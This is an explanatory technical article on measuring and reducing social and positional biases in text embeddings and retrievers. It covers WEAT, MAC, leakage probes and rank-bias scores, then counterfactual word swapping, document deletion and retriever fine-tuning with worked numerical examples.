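# Debiasing text embeddings by rebalanced retraining, fine-tuning losses and post-hoc filters

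## What text embeddings are and how their biases are measured

A text embedding is a list of numbers, called a vector, that represents a word, sentence or document. Engineers build embeddings so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together, which lets a computer compare meanings by arithmetic. Search engines use embeddings to find documents that answer a query but don't share its words, classifiers take them as input, and hiring software uses them to match CVs to job postings.

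The vectors also encode unintended regularities from the training text. If that text mostly describes engineers as men, the vector for "engineer" tends to be nearer to "he" than to "she". Debiasing means changing the embeddings to remove such a regularity while preserving their utility, which is how well they do their ordinary work. Choosing which regularities to remove is a judgement about society that mathematics does not settle. The same vectors that link women's names to family life also place flowers nearer than insects to pleasant words, and they closely track real employment figures. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.90 between the female association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations in the United States.

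### From text to vector

An encoder is the neural network that turns a text into its embedding. The early methods, word2vec and GloVe, essentially produced a lookup table that gives each word one vector, regardless of the sentence it appears in. GloVe counts how often words occur near each other and compresses the counts into about 300 numbers per word, so that words with similar neighbours get similar vectors.

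Modern encoders work on whole passages. They split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a starting vector for each one. Network layers then adjust each token's vector based on the tokens around it. Finally, pooling reduces these vectors to one, either by averaging them or by keeping only the vector of a designated token, such as the first or the last. The final vector has the same length whether the text is a three-word query or a full page. For years most encoders were based on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Developers now also build them from large language models, as *When Text Embedding Meets Large Language Model* (Nie, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes.

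The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. An encoder used for search is called a retriever. The search system embeds all its documents in advance, embeds each query as it arrives, and ranks the documents by their cosine similarity to the query.

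A language model's raw vectors do this job badly, because they crowd into a narrow cone where even unrelated texts come out as similar. Contrastive training spreads them apart. Each training example has an anchor (say, a search query), a positive (a document that answers it) and several negatives (documents that do not). With $h$, $h^+$ and $h^-_j$ for their embeddings and $s$ for a similarity score, the standard loss, InfoNCE, is

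$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\frac{\exp(s(h,h^+))}{\exp(s(h,h^+))+\sum_j \exp(s(h,h^-_j))}$$

averaged over all anchors. Suppose there is one negative and $s$ is plain cosine similarity. If the positive scores 0.8 and the negative 0.6, the loss is 0.60; if training moves them to 0.9 and 0.1, it drops to 0.37. So training pulls matching texts together and pushes the others away. Nothing in the formula mentions meaning, however. Any feature that happens to separate positives from negatives in the training data lowers the loss, including features that have nothing to do with whether a document answers the query.

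### Four things called bias

The literature uses the one word for at least four faults, and a remedy for one need not touch the others.

Stereotyped association means that words for one group lie nearer to certain traits, roles or jobs than words for another group do. In GloVe, men's first names lie nearer to words like "salary" and "office", and women's to words like "home" and "wedding". Such associations persist in models newer than static lookup tables like GloVe. *Bias in Text Embedding Models* (2024) examined nine popular models, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Cohere, and found that all of them linked some professions to gendered terms, though the strength of the links varied greatly between models and the results were quite sensitive to the exact wording.

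Leakage is how accurately a newly trained classifier can predict an attribute from the embeddings. The attribute is the property whose influence a developer wants to remove, such as gender or religion. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, demonstrated leakage in DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict which emoji fits a sentence. DeepMoji was not trained to recognise writers, but its vectors contained a good deal of information about their race, gender and age. Embeddings can leak an attribute without encoding a stereotype, because a writer's dialect alone can be enough to predict it.

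Search results can be skewed too. When searches for a famous athlete don't specify a gender, the top document may be about a man far more often than about a woman. Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, found that GTE-base, a small open retriever, favoured documents about men and, on political questions, documents with liberal views. Part of any such skew comes from the document collection, and it is hard to separate from the part that comes from the retriever.

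The fourth fault is sensitivity to non-social features, of which position is the best studied. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant text into documents or deleted parts of them, and compared each altered document's embedding with the original's. Changes at the start lowered the cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports tests in which retrievers consistently gave a document a lower score when the sentence containing the answer was moved away from the beginning. Retrievers can also be sensitive to a text's source, ranking a passage written by a language model above a human-written one of similar meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this bias to training data in which surface features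 of the text happen to predict relevance. Multilingual retrievers can be sensitive to language as well, ranking a document in the query's language above a better one in another language.

### Measuring association: WEAT, SEAT and MAC

The standard measure of stereotyped association is the Word Embedding Association Test, or WEAT, which Caliskan and colleagues modelled on a psychological test, the Implicit Association Test. Psychologists time how quickly people pair two concepts; WEAT substitutes cosine similarity for reaction time. It needs two equal-sized sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$ (male names and female names), and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$ (career words and family words). For each target word $w$, the association score is

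$$s(w,A,B)=\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\operatorname{mean}_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size compares the two target sets:

$$d=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s(x,A,B)-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

Two dimensions are enough to see how it works. Let "salary", the only career word, be (1, 0), and "home", the only family word, (0, 1). Give four names invented vectors of length 1:

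| Name | Vector | cos with "salary" | cos with "home" | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Paul | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Amy | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |
| Lisa | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |

The male names average 0.44 and the female names −0.44, a difference of 0.88. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.50, gives a $d$ of about 1.76. The maximum is 2.0, as Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) noted in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an earlier draft of the same work. The toy example would reach it if John's vector matched Paul's and Amy's matched Lisa's. Because of the division, $d$ reflects how cleanly the two groups separate, not how far apart they are, so it would still be 1.76 if all four scores were ten times smaller.

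The p-value comes from a permutation test, which splits the target words into two equal-sized sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as in the real grouping. With four names there are only six splits, too few to conclude anything. The real test used eight names on each side, which gives 12,870 splits, and found $d$ = 1.81 on GloVe with a p-value of about 0.001.

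Current encoders still produce large WEAT effect sizes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied WEAT to Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding, using as targets 20 job postings in "agentic" language (assertive, competitive) and 20 in "communal" language (supportive, cooperative). Effect sizes ranged from 1.01 to 1.45, in the direction of the stereotype. Psychologists usually count 0.8 as large, but WEAT compares words and postings rather than people, so its effect sizes are not directly comparable with those from human studies.

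WEAT was designed for single words. May and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, adapted it by slotting each word into bland templates such as "This is Katie." and "Katie is here.", and embedding the resulting sentences. Their Sentence Encoder Association Test, SEAT, leaves the arithmetic alone. If $E$ is the encoder, $\mathcal{T}$ the set of templates and $X'=\{E(\tau(w)) : w\in X,\ \tau\in\mathcal{T}\}$ the set of sentence vectors for $X$, with $Y'$, $A'$ and $B'$ defined likewise from their own templates, then

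$$d_{\text{SEAT}}=\frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X'}s(x,A',B')-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y'}s(y,A',B')}{\operatorname{std}_{t\in X'\cup Y'}\,s(t,A',B')}$$

Whole sentences can also be used to test for stereotypes that single words express poorly. One of the new tests gave an engineer "with superior technical skills" either a man's or a woman's name and checked which version's embedding lay nearer to those of words for likability. May and colleagues warned that although a high score can reveal a bias, a low score does not rule one out.

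Both tests compare exactly two groups, which suits binary gender and little else. For race and religion, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, introduced MAC. They called it "mean average cosine similarity", but the formula uses cosine distance, one minus the similarity:

$$\text{MAC}(T,\mathcal{A})=\frac{1}{|T|\,|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t\in T}\sum_{A_j\in\mathcal{A}}\operatorname{mean}_{a\in A_j}\bigl(1-\cos(t,a)\bigr)$$

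Here $T$ is the set of group words (church, synagogue, mosque) and $\mathcal{A}$ contains the sets of words that should be unrelated to them (violent, liberal). A value near 1 means the two are unrelated on average, so debiasing should raise MAC. In word2vec vectors from American Reddit posts, Manzini and colleagues measured values of 0.623 for gender, 0.892 for race and 0.859 for religion before debiasing.

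*Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* (2021) points out that MAC averages direct distances and never contrasts one group with another. The toy vectors, for example, have a MAC of 0.34. If all four names were on the diagonal between "salary" and "home", gender would make no difference, yet MAC would fall to 0.29, which counts as a worse score.

### Measuring leakage and skewed results

The leakage test needs no word lists, but it does need texts labelled with the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg froze the trained encoder, embedded labelled tweets, and trained a fresh classifier, the "attacker", to predict the label from the vectors alone. If the attacker beats chance on examples it has not seen, the attribute has leaked. On DeepMoji's vectors, the best attackers reached 84.7% for race, 67.2% for gender and 67.1% for age, against 50% for guessing. The race figure needs careful interpretation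 because its labels were themselves predicted from location and wording, and in effect separated African-American English from Standard American English.

The attacker's data must be balanced. If most positive tweets in the sample came from men, an attacker could score well on gender just by detecting sentiment, and the test would show a false leak. Imbalance in the encoder's training data, however, increases real leakage. An encoder trained for sentiment leaked race at 64.5% when race and sentiment were independent in its training data, and at 73.5% when they were correlated.

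Measured leakage also depends on the kind of classifier used. Elazar and Goldberg used a small neural network, while *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which studies the vectors that language models export when they summarise clinical notes, uses logistic regression. Logistic regression can only find an attribute that a flat boundary separates, so a neural network can detect attributes that it misses.

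For skewed search results the usual score is rank bias, RaB, from Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*. Each document $d$ gets a male magnitude $m(d)$ and a female magnitude $f(d)$, based on how often it contains any of 32 male words (he, man) or 32 female ones. A simpler version just records 1 if any such word occurs and 0 if none does. For a query $q$ and its top $t$ documents,

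$$\text{RaB}_t(q)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\bigl(m(d_i)-f(d_i)\bigr)$$

and the system's score is the average over many queries that mention no gender. Positive values mean a tilt towards men. A companion score, ARaB, averages RaB over every cutoff from 1 to $t$, so the top of the list weighs more. Say the first of two results contains "he" and the second contains no gendered word: in the simpler version RaB is 0.5 and ARaB 0.75. Reverse the order and RaB stays at 0.5, while ARaB drops to 0.25.

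On 1,765 such queries, with a cutoff of five documents, the keyword-matching method BM25 scored 0.074 and a BERT model 0.106. The BERT model re-ordered BM25's results by processing the query and a passage together, without producing separate embeddings, so it was not a retriever in the sense used here. Both scores can be computed for any ranking, and *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (2025) still uses them.

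Kim and colleagues simplify the idea by considering only the top document for each question. A language model judges whether it concerns a woman (+1) or a man (−1), and the score is the average over all questions, with the sign reversed from the original measure. GTE-base scored −0.25 for gender, meaning that the top document concerned a man 25 percentage points more often than a woman. It scored −0.43 on the political scale, a lean towards liberal views.

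Debiasing papers also often use StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which measure word probabilities rather than embeddings. *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these two kinds of measure. StereoSet counts how often a language model gives a stereotyped completion a higher probability than an anti-stereotyped one. CrowS-Pairs compares two nearly identical sentences and counts how often the model gives the more stereotyped one the higher probability. An unbiased model would score 50% on either benchmark. Both apply to an encoder only if it can still predict missing words, as BERT can.

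### Where the remedies act

All the remedies intervene somewhere on the same short pipeline. Take a retriever that matches CVs to job postings. Its developer collects training data $D$, pairs of postings and suitable CVs; adjusts the encoder's weights $\theta$ to make a loss $L$ small on that data; and then runs every new text $x$ through the encoder to get a finished vector $z$:

$$D\;\rightarrow\;\theta=\arg\min_\theta L(E_\theta;D)\;\rightarrow\;z=E_\theta(x)$$

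Retraining on rebalanced data changes $D$ but not the loss. The developer might add copies of each CV with "he" and "she" swapped (counterfactual data augmentation), or choose the pairs so that an irrelevant feature no longer predicts the match. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, used the second method for position bias, training on documents with the answer at the beginning, middle or end.

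Fine-tuning with a debiasing loss changes $L$. In adversarial fine-tuning, a second network is trained to predict the attribute from $z$, and the encoder's loss rises when that network's predictions are accurate. A disentanglement loss penalises the encoder for mixing information about the attribute with the rest of the text's meaning.

A post-hoc filter leaves $D$, $L$ and $\theta$ unchanged and replaces $z$ with $g(z)$. The function $g$ can be a projection that deletes the bias subspace, the direction or few directions along which the groups differ. It can also be a small trained network. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) trains such a network on pairs made of a sentence and a copy with the gendered words swapped, as in counterfactual data augmentation, but doesn't change the encoder. A company that buys its embeddings from a provider and has no access to the training data or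 the weights can still apply a post-hoc filter to the vectors it receives.

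## Retraining on text with group words swapped

An encoder that reads mostly about male engineers can be given text in which engineers are women just as often. Counterfactual data augmentation produces such text by adding swapped copies, so that "he is an engineer" gains the partner "she is an engineer". Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, proposed the method and defined it. Let $D$ be a set of training examples, each with an input $x$ and a correct output $y$, and let $c$ be the swap. The new training set is

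$$D'=D\cup\{(c(x),\,y):(x,y)\in D\}$$

Each swapped copy keeps the original text's label $y$, so the method assumes that a swap changes the group and nothing else that matters. When training needs no labels, as with GloVe, the method adds the copies to the corpus.

### From word list to retrained encoder

Swapping starts with a list of word pairs, which Lu and colleagues wrote by hand, from he–she and king–queen to landlord–landlady. A program then replaced every listed word with its partner. English pronouns complicate this because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his". A part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word's grammatical role, determines which one applies, so that "her teacher was proud of her" becomes "his teacher was proud of him". This problem is easy to overlook, as in the usage example for *FairLangProc*, a Python debiasing toolkit (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo,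 2025). It pairs "his" only with "hers", which would turn "his teacher" into "hers teacher".

Swapping every gendered word would turn "Queen Elizabeth" into "King Elizabeth", so Lu and colleagues left a gendered word unchanged whenever it referred to the same person as a proper noun. This rule requires information about which words in a text refer to the same person (coreference).

Then comes the retraining. Word2vec and GloVe are cheap enough to train from scratch on the enlarged corpus. With a larger encoder such as BERT, developers usually continue the original pretraining on a smaller set of swapped sentences: they hide some of the words and adjust the weights until the model predicts them well. Suppose the hidden word in a sentence about an engineer is "he" in the original and "she" in the copy. If the model gives "he" probability $p$ and "she" the rest, its average loss is

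$$-\tfrac12\ln p-\tfrac12\ln(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p=\tfrac12$. A cheaper version, which Pérez-Peralta and colleagues include in their toolkit, adds small new layers called adapters to the encoder and trains those on the swapped text.

### What the swap equalises and what it misses

For a word list that covers only "he" and "she", invented counts of how often two words occur near each other show the effect:

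| Words occurring together | Original text | Swapped copy | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineer, he | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| engineer, she | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| nurse, he | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| nurse, she | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| engineer, Tom | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| engineer, Mary | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| engineer, football | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| nurse, football | 3 | 3 | 6 |

GloVe fits its vectors to the logarithms of co-occurrence counts. If "engineer" occurs 80 times with "he" and 20 times with "she" in the original text, the gap between the logarithms is ln(80/20), about 1.39, which pulls "engineer" towards "he". Adding a copy of the text with "he" and "she" swapped makes both counts 100, so the gap becomes zero. If the list also swaps "his" and "her", the model can still learn that "he" and "she" differ, because "he" still occurs with "his" and "she" with "her".

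The counts in the lower rows double, but their proportions stay the same. "Engineer" still occurs four times as often with "Tom" as with "Mary", and it still shares a context with "football" that "nurse" mostly lacks. Words that were once associated with men can therefore stay close to each other even after the pronouns no longer link them to men. Researchers call this indirect bias. Some of it may be harmless, since engineers and cars are related for reasons that have little to do with gender.

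Lu and colleagues tested the method on two coreference systems and a small language model. It cut the coreference systems' bias towards pairing occupations with a stereotypical pronoun by 66% and 68%, while accuracy changed by no more than 0.2 points. In the language model, swapping every listed word cut bias by 85%, but the cut was only 46% when words tied to proper nouns were exempt. The 85% figure somewhat overstates the method's effect, because the test sentences differed only in words such as "he" and "she", which swapping had balanced in the training text. Lu and colleagues wrote that one would expect plain swapping to neutralise bias measured that way.

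### Pairing names and replacing text

The exemption for names can even reinforce the bias. If a text says that Tom is a powerful executive and then calls him "he", the rule leaves "he" in place, so the copy repeats the association between "he" and "powerful executive". In *It's All in the Name*, Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) swapped names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from United States Social Security records and paired each man's name with a woman's name of similar frequency and similar gender-specificity. Pairing by frequency alone could match John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have. They used name-recognition software to avoid swapping "rose" the flower or "mark" the verb.

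Hall Maudslay and colleagues also replaced text instead of adding it. They swapped the group words throughout each document with probability one half and kept only the result. This avoids the odd statistics of a doubled corpus, in which almost every word count is even and no word occurs exactly once. In the example above, "engineer" would occur with "he" and "she" about 50 times each on average. The corpus stays its original size, so training takes about half as long as on the doubled one.

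They trained word2vec on newswire (the Gigaword corpus) and on Wikipedia, then measured WEAT effect sizes:

| Training text | Maths–art, newswire | Maths–art, Wikipedia | Careers–family, newswire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.32 | 1.64 | 1.74 |
| Copies added, listed words swapped | 0.67 | 1.58 | 1.79 |
| Documents replaced, names swapped too | −0.19 | 1.05 | 1.45 |

Plain swapping barely changed the Wikipedia score. It also failed on careers and family, where the test represents gender with first names that are not in the original word list. Swapping names improved every score, but two of the three in the last row still exceed 1.

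Hall Maudslay and colleagues also checked for indirect bias. They took the 1,000 words most biased towards one gender in the original vectors and measured how cleanly they separated into male and female clusters after retraining. Replacing documents and swapping names reduced that separation by 58% on newswire and 39% on Wikipedia. But a classifier trained on some of the formerly biased words predicted which gender others had been biased towards with 88.9% accuracy on Wikipedia.

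The retrained vectors lost little utility. Their correlation with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.385 to 0.380 on newswire. They also retained legitimate knowledge of gender, including analogies like "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece". Deleting the bias subspace, by contrast, raised the error rate on such analogies from 9.3% to 27.1%.

### Repairing grammar in gendered languages

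In Spanish, changing a noun's gender also requires changing the words that agree with it. If only the noun changes in "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer), the result is "el ingeniera experto", where the article and adjective are still masculine. In *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019) repaired such sentences with a program that parses each one, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words need a new gender, and writes those words in their new forms.

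The inference uses a probability model over grammatical tags, such as "masculine singular". For a sentence with parse tree $T$ and tags $m_1,\dots,m_n$,

$$\Pr(m_1,\dots,m_n\mid T)\;\propto\prod_{(i,j)\in T}\phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i,m_j)$$

The factor $\psi$ is high when two grammatically linked words have tags that agree, given their parts of speech and the type of link. The factor $\phi_i$ is higher when a word keeps its original tag. Together they select the smallest change that makes the sentence grammatical, so "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" becomes "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta", with the verb "es" unchanged.

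On hand-checked Spanish sentences, the program produced the right form for 90% of the words, but it found only 74% of those that needed a new gender. It handled phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer) poorly, because nouns joined by "and" need not share a gender and the program could not detect that both nouns referred to one person.

Standard association tests for word embeddings do not work in languages with grammatical gender, so Zmigrod and colleagues evaluated language models instead. They trained the models on a million Wikipedia sentences in each of Spanish, French, Italian and Hebrew. Swaps with repaired grammar reduced stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish. Plain swaps taught the models bad grammar. In one Spanish example, the model trained on plain swaps gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher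 probability than the correct "el ingeniero bueno". These experiments do not show whether repaired text improves embeddings as much as it improves language models.

### Deleting or reweighting documents

A developer can also look for the documents that contribute most to the bias and drop them. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, defined a document's contribution as

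$$\Delta B=B(w)-B(\tilde w)$$

where $B$ is a bias score such as WEAT's effect size, $w$ the vectors trained on the full corpus and $\tilde w$ the vectors trained without that document. Retraining once per document would take far too long, so they estimated $\tilde w$. Removing document $k$ subtracts its word counts $X^{(k)}$ from the corpus total $X$. A technique called influence functions then uses the slope and curvature of GloVe's loss to approximate how far each word's vector would move. Only the few dozen words in the WEAT test need this calculation.

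Brunet and colleagues checked the estimates by deleting sets of documents and retraining, and the predicted and actual scores correlated almost perfectly ($r^2$ of at least 0.985). In a corpus of 1.4 million *New York Times* articles, deleting the 1,000 articles (0.07%) that most increased the association of science with men reversed the association. Deleting the top 10,000 reduced the effect size in word2vec from 1.35 to 0.11, even though the articles had been selected using GloVe. Performance on analogies did not change significantly.

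Many of the selected articles make sense. An obituary of the astronomer Kaj Aage Strand increased the bias most, while an article about the glass ceiling for women in astronomy was among those that reduced it most. But "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their WEAT lists, and a handful of documents can shift a rare word's vector a long way. Brunet and colleagues recognised this sensitivity as a weakness of WEAT. It also weakens the case for deleting documents, because a developer who selects them by their effect on a test may improve the test score more than the embeddings. Brunet and colleagues found that the science and arts words also moved as expected along a gender axis, but that check used the same words as the test.

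Reweighting makes a suspect document count for less instead of removing it. To count document $k$ at a fraction $\alpha$ of its normal weight, one subtracts $(1-\alpha)X^{(k)}$ instead of all of $X^{(k)}$, and the same approximation applies. Brunet and colleagues tested only deletion. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues describe another reweighting method, BLIND, which needs no labels or word lists for the attribute. A second classifier estimates the probability $q$ that the main model will get a training example right, and BLIND multiplies the example's loss by $(1-q)^\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$, an example with $q=0.9$ gets a weight of 0.01 and one with $q=0.5$ a weight of 0.25. This reduces bias only to the extent that the easy examples are the ones a stereotype helps to solve.

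### Continued pretraining on balanced news text

Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, applied swapping to BERT-base, BERT-large and DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. They collected news sentences that mentioned one of 60 occupations together with a gendered pronoun or a common first name, and added a swapped copy of each. The resulting sentences formed separate training sets for "he" and "she", "his" and "her", and male and female names, each with 6,288 to 6,848 sentences. They continued pretraining a separate copy of each model on each set for 200 passes.

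To measure bias they put each occupation into 51 sentences such as "… dreams of being a full-time engineer" and compared the probabilities that the model gave to a male and a female word in the gap. Their score, MALoR, is

$$\text{MALoR}=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left|\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2\frac{P_{ij}(\text{male term})}{P_{ij}(\text{female term})}\right|$$

for $M=60$ occupations and $N=51$ sentences. Zero means that the two terms are equally probable on average, and a score of 1 corresponds to one being typically twice as probable as the other. The scores after retraining are averages over five runs:

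| Model | he/she, before → after | his/her, before → after | Names, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 1.27 → 0.08 | 2.51 → 0.36 | 1.37 → 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 1.98 → 0.15 | 2.55 → 0.47 | 1.82 → 0.11 |

Before retraining, BERT-base made the favoured pronoun, "he" or "she", about 2.4 times as probable as the other. After retraining, the ratio was about 1.06. DistilBERT's scores fell too, though they kept fluctuating during training. The two BERT models' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on a standard test of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

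These are large reductions from very little text, but the same 60 occupations appeared in both training and testing, so it is unclear from the scores whether the effect extends to other occupations. Hossain and colleagues also measured predictions of hidden words, not distances between finished embeddings, and a model can predict hidden words evenly across genders while its sentence vectors still separate by gender. They did not debias RoBERTa and ALBERT, two relatives of BERT, because those models split many of the occupation words and names into pieces. This splitting complicates the scoring more than the swapping, which is done before a model splits the text.

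Swapping can also help without any retraining. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) describes an experiment with ELMo, an encoder that preceded BERT, in which the system embedded both a sentence and its swapped version and used the average:

$$z=\tfrac12\bigl(E(x)+E(c(x))\bigr)$$

If swapping twice restores the original, averaging gives a sentence and its counterpart exactly the same vector. Each text needs a second pass through the encoder. According to Hossain and colleagues' summary of that work, averaging succeeded only partly, mainly in simpler cases, while adding swapped text to the coreference system's training data worked well.

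### When the swap changes the meaning

Swapping group words balances "pregnant" between "he" and "she" just as it balances "engineer". Swapping "she is pregnant" adds "he is pregnant" to the corpus, and an encoder trained on both is likely to associate pregnancy less strongly with women. This may not matter for job matching, but a retriever for medical literature needs the association. Hall Maudslay and colleagues noted that words such as "breastfeed" and "uterus" have no counterpart to swap with. A developer can exempt sentences that contain such words, but must then decide which associations are facts to keep and which are stereotypes to remove.

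Swapping group words can make sentences about real people false. Hossain and colleagues trained on a sentence about Timothy Geithner, a former United States treasury secretary. Their swapped version changes his name to Cynthia Geithner and "give this guy some tips" to "give this feminine some tips". They then repeated the sentence with the other pairs of first names on their list. Such falsehoods may do little harm in a few thousand sentences, but they would appear throughout the training data of an encoder trained from scratch on a fully swapped encyclopedia. The usual tests of utility, such as word similarity and sentiment classification, would hardly detect the damage because they do not depend on who held which office.

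Even matched words can differ in more than gender. The list Lu and colleagues used pairs "governor" with "matron" and "bachelor" with "spinster", and the FairLangProc example pairs "priest" with "nun". Hall Maudslay and colleagues objected to pairing "manager" with "manageress" because it preserves a male reading of "manager", which has become neutral. They also pointed out that strict pairs leave out non-binary people. Later methods have a language model write the swapped sentence, which can avoid some of these mismatches.

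The assumption holds even less well for religion. "Church" can become "mosque" and "Bible" can become "Quran", but no Muslim office corresponds to "pope", and if "Ramadan" replaces "Lent", the rest of the text may describe the wrong customs and dates. With more than two groups, each text also needs a copy for every other group. For race, Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested swapping first names, which psychologists have used as a proxy. They knew of no attempt as of 2019 and expected suitable pairs to be hard to find.

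Gender has remained the main test case. Bansal (2022), in *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing*, found that most debiasing research concerned gender and that religious and cultural biases had received too little attention. Another 2022 survey, which compared five debiasing methods, however, extended swapping to race and religion. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026) also addresses gender. Swapping has no obvious use against position bias, since no pair of words stands for the beginning and the end of a document.

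## Retraining search embedders on rebalanced query and document pairs

A retriever learns to rank from training pairs. Its developer can choose which documents count as right or wrong answers to a query, which influences the retriever more directly than swapping words does.

Take one query with one positive and one negative document. Suppose each document's score is $s=t+wg$, where $t$ measures how well its topic matches the query, $g$ is 1 if it is about a woman and 0 if it is about a man, and $w$ is a weight that training adjusts. InfoNCE gives the positive a share $p$ and the loss is $-\ln p$:

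$$p=\frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+}+e^{s^-}},\qquad -\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w}=(1-p)\,(g^+-g^-)$$

Each training step moves $w$ in the direction of the second expression. If the positive is about a woman and the negative about a man, $w$ rises and documents about women score higher. The reverse case lowers $w$, and if both documents are about women, $w$ doesn't change. When the two mixed cases are equally common and equally hard, their effects cancel and only the topic is left to learn. A real encoder has no separate weight for gender, but training can change its vectors in ways that have the same effect.

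### Biasing a retriever the other way

Kim and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a retriever finds a document and a language model uses it to answer a question. Their retriever, GTE-base, favoured men and liberal views, so they fine-tuned it towards women and conservative views, deliberately avoiding balance.

They began with 172 training questions that could be answered with either a man's or a woman's name, and 600 political questions that each had a liberal and a conservative answer. They searched three document collections three times for each gender question: once with the plain question, once with an added instruction to answer with a female name, and once with an added instruction to answer with a male name. They kept the top three results of each search as candidates, which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled. Documents about women became positives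 and documents about men became negatives. Both kinds came from searches for the same question, so they differed little in topic. The political data came from a similar procedure, but its labels are noisy. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human annotators on political leaning 60% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64% of the time.

The loss was InfoNCE with several positives per query. Fine-tuning on a few hundred questions can easily damage an encoder, and Kim and colleagues tried two ways to limit this. Partial fine-tuning changes only the last one to four layers. Weight averaging fine-tunes the whole encoder and then mixes the result with the original:

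$$\theta=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}$$

They used five values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.9, which together with ordinary full fine-tuning made ten variants. Training each variant with every combination of two learning rates and three training lengths produced 60 retrievers per bias, or 120 across the two biases. Each took less than two hours to train on one graphics processor (GPU).

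Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write two documents about men and two about women for each gender question. Even on this balanced collection, GTE-base scored −0.52, a strong lean towards men, so a shortage of documents about women was not the only cause of the skew. Fine-tuning raised the score to as high as 1.00, the maximum lean towards women. Light fine-tuning reversed the bias with little loss of accuracy on a small question-answering test.

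### Why neutral was usually not the best setting

Kim and colleagues then connected 20 of the retrievers for each bias to six language models and scored the final answers on the same scale. The answers' bias rose in a straight line with the retriever's, which they wrote as

$$R=s\,E+L+\varepsilon$$

Here $R$ is the bias of the answers, $E$ that of the retriever, and $L$ that of the language model when it answers without a document. The sensitivity $s$ is how far the answers move when $E$ moves by one, and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else, such as irrelevant documents. The answers balance out when

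$$E^*=-\frac{L+\varepsilon}{s}$$

All six language models favoured men when they answered alone, with $L$ between −0.51 and −0.67, and a neutral retriever does not offset that bias. With the unmodified GTE-base ($E=-0.25$), Llama 3.1 8B's answers scored −0.62, and the fitted line reaches zero at $E=0.38$. A line through those two points gives a score of about −0.37 at $E=0$, so a neutral retriever would have left more than half of the bias. For the three Llama models and Gemma 2 27B, the best retriever's gender score was between 0.32 and 0.38.

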